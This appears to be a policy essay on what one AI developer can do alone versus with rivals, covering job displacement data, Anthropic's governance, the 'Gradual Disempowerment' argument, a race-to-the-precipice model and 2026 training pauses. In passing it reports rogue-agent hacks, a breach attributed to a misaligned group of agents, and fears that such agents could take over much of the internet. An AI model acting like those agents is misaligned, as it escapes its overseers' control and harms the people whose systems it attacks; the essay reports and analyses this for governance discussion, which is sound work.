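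Developers also have little incentive to look for failures between products. The people suing OpenAI over ChatGPT can name one product and one company, but a patient who went without the drug would find three developers whose models had each behaved reasonably. Hammond and colleagues list liability for such harms as a question that still needs work. A developer that paid for a realistic simulation would bear the whole cost, while most of the benefit would go to hospitals and patients who are not its customers.

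## Structural harms: jobs, concentrated power and weakened human influence

When an employer uses AI to answer customers and cut its wage bill, people lose their jobs even though no one has misused the model and it works correctly. The developer can't prevent those losses by fixing the model. Withholding it usually doesn't help much either, because the employer can buy from another developer. The main structural harm a developer can reduce alone is the concentration of power within the developer itself.

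### Why refusing to sell automation saves few jobs

Suppose AI could do 10,000 call-centre jobs, and developer A would supply the AI for 4,000 (40%) of them. A refuses to sell to employers that plan to cut staff. If the employers behind 95% of those 4,000 jobs buy from a rival instead, A's refusal saves 200 jobs at first. But the employers that kept their staff now have higher costs than their competitors. If they lose half their business, 100 of those 200 jobs go too, and A's refusal has saved only 1% of the original 10,000.

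In general, the number of jobs saved is

$$J a (1 - s)(1 - c),$$

where $J$ is the number of jobs AI could do, $a$ the developer's share of them, $s$ the share of refused business that goes to a rival, and $c$ the share of the remaining jobs that disappear because automated competitors are cheaper. These numbers are invented, but $s$ is probably higher here than for misuse. An attacker has to look for a willing model in secret and may give up, whereas an employer wants a legal product that rivals advertise. The last factor has no counterpart in misuse, since an attacker who does without AI doesn't lose customers to one who uses it.

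A developer with a clear lead can delay job losses until a rival catches up, but recent leads have lasted only months. That may be enough time to repair software, but it does little for someone who expects to work for another thirty years.

### What the employment figures of 2026 show

US payroll data show no general loss of jobs to AI so far, but they show a growing gap for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

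For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

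Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present the 19% gap as the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they adjust for how much education each occupation requires, the two groups of occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the argument that higher rates caused it. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their work.

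Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in a monthly national survey. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was no higher than usual for the season in June, July and August 2026. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant increase in 2026.

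Both results can be true, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. The survey also covers far fewer people than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate effect. French data point to a similar change in hiring. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, employers have cut permanent hires of young people more sharply in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

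Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, as Fortune (2026) recounts. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. The payroll figures could reflect the beginning of what he described, but the change so far is much smaller, and the five years run until 2030.

### Anthropic's plan for job losses

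The economic policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June ties the American government's response to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, investment accounts for citizens, tax credits for companies that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, and rules or incentives to slow the replacement of workers |
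| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support and new taxes, with no specific policies endorsed yet |

The unemployment rate is easy to understand, but it can fall even when employment doesn't rise. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes November's fall to people leaving the workforce, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. A 10% trigger could also miss a collapse in entry-level hiring, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Anthropic recommends watching wages, underemployment and participation as well, but sets no thresholds for them.

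Anthropic insists that any rules to slow job displacement apply to everyone, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not". The call-centre example supports this. The argument is stronger for jobs than for most of the risks to which developers apply it, because customers can legally and easily buy a substitute. But it only justifies continuing to sell, not waiting for rivals before measuring the harm, publishing data or paying for research.

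A single company can do the most about structural harms by helping to measure them. Only Anthropic can supply data on how people use Claude, for example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on its published data to distinguish between AI replacing tasks and assisting with them. Anthropic has also set out a method for tracking employment before the effects become obvious, which it hopes will identify the most vulnerable jobs. It concedes in the framework that one company's data can't give the whole picture, and it wants the government to require reports from all developers, including itself. It could publish its own part of such a report without waiting for that requirement.

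Money is a weaker tool. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the announcement accompanying the framework, promises $200 million for research on promising policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. Shared among ten million unemployed people, that $350 million would come to $35 each. It is also about 0.3% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its November share offering (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The research could still be worth much more than it costs if it stops a government from spending billions on retraining that doesn't work.

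A developer can also design products that make staff more productive instead of replacing them, and Anthropic encourages its customers to use AI this way. But the customer decides, and can use the same model to have five people do the work of ten.

### Power inside the developer

A ruler who wants to use force against the public has always needed many people to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that an army of autonomous drones could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to resist. Amodei argues that neither companies nor governments can safely be given full control of AI.

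Some of this danger arises inside developers. Senior staff can use a powerful model before outsiders know it exists, and they could remove its safeguards or secretly train it to favour their own interests. A developer can make this harder by requiring several people to approve any change to training, recording all internal use and letting outsiders inspect the records.

Such limits work well even if only one developer adopts them. A malicious user whom one developer turns away can try another, but an executive whom a developer restrains has no access to a rival's unreleased models. The developer therefore removes its whole share of the risk, which may be large. As with misalignment, the danger is smaller at a company well behind the frontier and greatest at one far ahead, so a developer that wants to lead for the sake of safety needs stricter internal limits than its rivals do.

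#### Who controls Anthropic

A company's formal control structure also limits its leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and also the founders | 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
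| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Public shareholders have almost no say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and they can do so without losing their joint vote. If a majority of them can't agree, that vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The joint vote ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

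This arrangement protects the company from investors who want it to spend less on safety. It protects the company less from the founders, who had no extra voting power before the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The trust's power to choose most directors is the main check on them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the check is weakest when employees side with the founders, which is likely at a company whose employees believe in its mission.

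A trust also needs members who can recognise a dangerous decision. The four serving in October came from global health, national security, central banking and physics, and a fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members could hire experts, but they would still depend on the company for much of what they know about its models.

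#### Rivals and governments

Anthropic's trust can't appoint directors at Meta or xAI. If one person controls a rival with equally powerful models, Anthropic's internal checks don't limit what that person can do.

Refusing certain customers or uses reduces risk less than restraining insiders does, because a refused customer can get the capability elsewhere. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court ruled in August 2026 that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling helps developers that want to refuse, but a government can still buy from a more willing company, run an open-weight model or train its own.

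A developer's refusal may delay a project, and it can make the public aware of what a government wants to do. But stopping the use requires a law that binds the government whichever model it chooses. For example, Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and stopping the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

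People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles.
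3. Organisations that hand more work and decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, so even reluctant ones follow.
4. People lose leverage as organisations stop needing them. A strike by workers whom AI could replace tomorrow threatens nobody.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws and the media, and the new laws make it harder for people to regain control.
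6. In the end people may be unable to reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without any AI system rebelling or progress making a sudden leap, even if each system did what its developer or owner intended. In a hypothetical country where every AI system obeys its owner, companies ask their systems to cut costs, and the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages falls from 70% to 10%. The finance ministry asks its system how to protect revenue, and the system correctly advises looking after the few companies that now pay most of the tax. Ministers then have less reason to care what ordinary voters want.

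Even if generous income support left everyone comfortable, people would still depend on a government that no longer needed them, which is a different harm from unemployment.

When the paper came out, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that this outcome seems implausible if individual systems can be aligned cheaply and reliably. He argued that people with loyal and very capable AI advisers would learn what was happening to them. The advisers could also manage their savings, follow politics for them and negotiate with other people's advisers. He was more worried that a few humans would use AI to seize power.

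Good advice may not solve the collective action problem. Each company's adviser might explain that universal automation will weaken everyone and still recommend automating, because the company would go bankrupt if it alone held back. Greenblatt's objection succeeds if AI makes binding agreements much easier to reach, which is possible because AI systems could negotiate quickly and check each other's compliance. It also matters who has a good adviser. Someone with no savings and an ordinary chatbot has little bargaining power against a company that runs a million agents.

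A second objection is that people don't have to be economically useful to keep their rights. Democracies protect children and pensioners, who do little paid work, and law, property and the vote could protect everyone else too. But children and pensioners live among working relatives who vote and pay taxes, so their example doesn't show how institutions would behave if hardly anyone's work mattered. Oil-rich states are a less reassuring comparison, because some political scientists think that governments funded by oil are less accountable when they don't need to tax their citizens. Norway has kept strong institutions despite its oil wealth, but it had them before it found the oil, which is a reason to strengthen other countries' institutions early.

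People may also remain useful, in which case the second step would never go very far. The payroll evidence doesn't settle this, because it shows that employers have barely begun to do without people, and the early years of a gradual process would look the same. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a largely Chinese group of experts and companies, judges that structural effects on employment and education are accumulating slowly. It recommends continuous monitoring and early adjustment for such harms, because waiting for unmistakable damage wastes the time available.

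One developer can do very little about the process as a whole. Aligning its own models better doesn't remove the competitive pressure in the third step, and withholding them fails for the same reason it does with jobs. It could publish how often its customers let AI make decisions that people used to make, which would give governments something to monitor. It could also build tools that help large groups of people reach agreements. Agreement among large groups is where Greenblatt, who is optimistic, and Kulveit, who is pessimistic, disagree most.

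### Responsibility beyond market share

Even if structural harms mostly need collective action, a developer with a fifth of the market may have more than a fifth of the responsibility for them. The World Internet Conference's report suggests that responsibility should follow each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. A developer has more of these than its sales suggest. It learns what its next model can do months before the affected workers do, and it alone holds the records of how people use its products. The asbestos case in the second section also counts against dividing responsibility by market share, since each mine contributed to the harm although none could have prevented it alone.

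Developers also help write the rules. Anthropic points out that only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law and support workers comprehensively through the transition, but Amodei has also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses. That kind of influence extends beyond a company's share of sales, and a company that lobbies against common rules can't use their absence as an excuse.

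There is a limit to how much responsibility a developer should take. If one company were so far ahead of its competitors that it could save an occupation's jobs by refusing to automate them, its unelected executives would be deciding who keeps their livelihood.

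## Slowing AI development alone or together

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It is the hardest thing for one company to achieve alone, because a developer that slows down may barely slow overall AI progress if another leading company keeps going. By contrast, a developer can fix harms caused by its own chatbot whatever its rivals do.

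Suppose developer A is two months ahead of B and eight months ahead of C, and all three normally progress at the same speed.

| Who stops | For how long | Delay to the frontier | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 1 month | A leads B by 1 month |
| A | 6 months | 2 months | B leads A by 4 months |
| A and B | 6 months | 6 months | A leads B and C by 2 months |
| A and B | 12 months | 8 months | C leads A by 4 months |
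| A, B and C | 12 months | 12 months | Unchanged |

If the leading developer and any others that join it pause for $p$ months, and the leader is $\ell$ months ahead of the nearest developer that continues, the pause delays the frontier by $\min(p, \ell)$ months. In a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. By those figures, the leading company could delay the frontier by a few months at most if it paused alone, and all the American companies together could delay it by 6–12 months.

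The formula does not account for rivals' reactions. The delay is longer if rivals depend on copying the leader, and shorter if they spend more because they see a chance to overtake it. The formula also leaves out the benefit of stopping to repair a faulty training process, which reduces the risk from a developer's own models even if other developers keep advancing the frontier. Such a repair can be worthwhile however far the developer is from the frontier, and it needs nobody else's agreement.

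### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a much-cited model of why competitors take too little care. In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins.
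4. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$, and a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.
5. If a rival builds a safe AI, the losing teams each get $1 - e$, where $e$ is their *enmity*. At $e = 0$ they don't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a $1/n$ chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises that chance by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

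$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. More rivals or more enmity mean less care. A larger $\mu$ means more care, because ability then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, again up to 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, so a narrow lead makes it less careful.

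The formulas give the following chances of disaster for $\mu = 2$, where the gap in ability between two teams can be up to twice the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, $e = 0.5$** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, $e = 0.5$** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **2 teams, $e = 1$** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
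| **5 teams, $e = 1$** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team without this knowledge has no particular reason to take risks, but a team that knows it is weak does, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

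The result about knowledge complicates proposals to slow down together, since nobody can check an agreement without information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Inspectors could partly solve the problem by reporting whether a company keeps its promises without revealing how capable its next model is. In any case, independent testers already rank the leading models soon after release, so the companies are much closer to the last column than to the first.

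The percentages don't estimate the real danger. The model has one winner, and only that team's level of care affects the risk. It also has only one round, so no team can pause, make a promise or respond to a rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects every firm equally. And the model treats precautions only as a burden, although customers may pay more for a safer product. Some precautions certainly are a burden. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

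*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors race rather than slow down, however large the potential catastrophe is. This can happen when a company would suffer the same disaster whether it or an equally careless rival caused it, because making the disaster worse then doesn't make losing the race any more attractive.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's interest, arguing that people overestimate the rewards and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments apply better to governments than to companies, because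 a government bears much more of the harm from a disaster in its own country than a company does, and it can make every developer there slow down at once.

### The argument over pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its models became too capable to control. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic worries that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

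A commenter under StanislavKrym's post gives a hypothetical example in which AI development has an 80% chance of going well if the careful company does it quickly, and only 60% if anyone else does. In that case, the chance of a good outcome falls if the careful company stops and the others don't.

In the example, a pause means leaving the race permanently. But if a company with a two-month lead pauses for one month, it delays the frontier by the full month and still leads afterwards. The objection is much stronger against a pause that lasts longer than the lead or has no end date. The objection also depends on the company being right that it is safer than its rivals, and METR's review of Anthropic's evidence gave little reason to assume that.

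A careful company that falls behind may also lose influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this influence the "race to the top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals adopt it because they want the same staff, customers and reputation. For example, when new recruits chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He stresses that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He thinks the race to the top works best for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others.

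The recruiting story is plausible, but it is Amodei's own account, and it omits how burdensome the practices were. A rival that copies an easy practice to attract researchers might still refuse to delay a model by two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's "top" is still far from safe enough. How good the trade is depends on whether rivals copy Anthropic's caution as readily as its speed.

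Supporters of a pause think it can also influence other developers and governments. Rivals under pressure from their own staff may find it easier to slow down once a leading developer has done so, and a government may take a warning more seriously from a company that has given something up. Nobody has tested this properly, but developers slowed parts of their work several times in 2026.

### What developers did in 2026 and what they asked for

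| | Who | What they did themselves | What they asked of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June** | Anthropic | Published internal data on how AI speeds up its research | A way for developers and governments to slow or pause together |
| **July** | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Signed a public statement | American support for an international effort to build tools for pacing |
| **August** | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Tools for coordinating pacing between companies and countries |
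| **Early September** | Anthropic | Disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models | A lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace itself |
| **Mid-September** | Amodei, for Anthropic | Committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's | The same access at rivals, common limits in democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments |
| **November** | Amodei, for Anthropic | Delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period | Laws that include a 60–90-day waiting period |

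#### June and July: asking for a brake

The June appeal was about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, Anthropic argued that the world would be better off with a way "to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that Anthropic also said a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced developers in more than one country. These statements did not commit Anthropic to slowing its own development.

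The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, saw an inconsistency and argued that a company with the best model that wants a slowdown should stop using that model for frontier AI research, while giving everyone else access to it. He said the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That holds only until a rival uses the model to catch up and go further, and Howard doesn't want AI research to slow down. But the leading company could have done this in June without an agreement, and the waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November is a short version of it.

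Employees of several companies joined the call for a way to slow AI development on 28 July, a week after news of the Hugging Face breach. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to help develop those tools, but not to slow anything yet.

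Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. In an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed it, based on LinkedIn figures for the size of each workforce. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was missing, which matters because the fastest developer outside a joint slowdown limits how effective it can be.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, welcomed the statement but thought it understated the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, someone would close it at once. He wanted the statement to mention an option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording but thought it would have lost many signatories. The milder wording won wide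 support partly because it didn't require any signatory's employer to do anything.

#### August and September: pausing after incidents

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it improved isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

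The policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. So a promise that a company makes alone can change what it does, even in a race. OpenAI stayed competitive after the pause, since a later Astra model ranked second among all models in mid-November. But the pause was mainly for repairs. It made OpenAI's own training safer and was too short and too partial to slow the frontier much. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the time that it was important to start building tools for coordinating such pacing "across labs and across countries".

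Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents with Anthropic's own models, so the company may well have paused without OpenAI's example or the employees' statement. Roon, a popular AI commentator, suggested that the statement had worked, but the order of the announcements doesn't show whether either one influenced Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

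#### Amodei's two essays

Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. By 2026 he thought current models were a "gold mine" for such research, that AI was speeding up its own development, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

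He proposed three steps, each needing more cooperation than the last:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside experts get ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check a company's safety practices and report incidents.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
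3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, in spite of the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and has since begun working with evaluators. This step makes later promises to slow down easier to check, but it does not slow development by itself.

In November, Amodei proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60–90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).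 That is less than a quarter of the shortest period proposed for the law, which fits Amodei's argument that a company acting alone can delay only for a limited time.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Anthropic sounded more open to a pause in June, when it wanted the world to have the option of a temporary one.

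### How much time the delays buy

Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei calls this six-week postponement "very substantial" in so close a race. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, based on the forecasting model used by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most progress continues during the six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues.

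A waiting period that recurs with each new AI model seems to slow progress more than a single postponement does. If developers applied a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the median modeled delay would be about two weeks for fully automated AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A 60–90-day wait would delay these by about two months and 3.5–5 months. That estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

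Amodei says the main purpose of the six-week delay is to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. If Anthropic does both by January, the delay will have reduced the risk from its next model even if it barely slowed anyone else.

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and need the computers for later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could give a better answer if Anthropic lets them see its earlier training schedule and publish what they find.

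### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies decide who sets the pace of frontier AI development. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf thinks the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way, with the promise it dropped in February as a precedent.

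Karpf disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can punish the banks, but evaluators invited in by a company have no such power. Karpf argues that if they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in the company. Karpf expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

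METR's October review shows that outsiders can publish harsh findings about Anthropic, although the company could have vetoed that review. Amodei's November proposal also answers part of the objection, because it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models, but it would not settle who pays the evaluators or where they work next. Karpf also endorses an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could use its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively.

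The leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current order. Anthropic made its June appeal while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. But a self-interested proposal can still reduce risk, so it is better to judge it by its details than by the company's motives. A cap on everyone's speed would protect the leader's position, while a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader more than its followers, which could use the time to catch up. In the race model, a leader with a smaller lead takes less care. A joint limit has to prevent companies from gaining an advantage when their rivals hold back.

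The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly over China. Lifland supports embedded evaluators and the waiting period, but reads the November essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

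Their disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But he estimates that the American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, so even if they all stopped together, China might catch up in less than a year. His plan also relies on talks with China and on export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, to lengthen that lead. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many years, export controls are unlikely to provide enough time, and an agreement with China becomes necessary.

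## How safety documents separate a company's own promises from what they ask of everyone

A developer that won't slow down alone can still state what it would do if its rivals were careful too. Several safety documents include such statements alongside promises that hold whatever rivals do and advice for the whole industry. The three are often worded similarly, so readers can easily credit a company with a promise it hasn't made.

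### How to tell a promise from a recommendation

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. It contains five kinds of statement, which differ in what happens if Anthropic doesn't meet them.

| Kind of statement | Example | If Anthropic falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that holds whatever rivals do | Publish a risk report every three to six months | It has broken its policy |
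| Promise that depends on rivals | Delay development if it has a significant lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained | It has broken its policy, provided it had judged that the condition applied |
| Public goal | Get better than outside testers at finding holes in its safeguards by January 2027 | It reports that it missed the goal |
| Expectation | Keep meeting the industry-wide standard on misalignment | Its forecast was wrong |
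| Recommendation | Every frontier developer should make a strong argument that its models are safe | Nothing |

"We will" usually marks a promise, "we expect" a forecast, and "a frontier developer should" a recommendation. It also matters who decides when a promise applies. Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise sets no condition about rivals, but it depends on Anthropic's beliefs. Only Anthropic knows those, so outsiders couldn't tell when it ought to stop.

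A company can also make a small promise that doesn't depend on its rivals. Anthropic, for example, has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

A company can change even an unconditional promise. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic revised the policy four times between the February rewrite and July, mostly in small ways.

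### What Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do

Most of the unconditional promises in Anthropic's policy are about procedure. The company will show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, let staff report violations anonymously, and protect them from retaliation. It won't use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it will pay an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

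Anthropic's clearest promise about safeguards is to maintain or improve its existing protections against people with basic technical training using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, vetting of exempt users and some security measures. Anthropic expects them to meet its own recommendation for the industry, but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

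### One row of the table in full

The policy's main table has three columns, which list a capability threshold, Anthropic's plan for itself, and its recommendation for every frontier developer. In the row on automated research, there is a wide gap between the plan and the recommendation.

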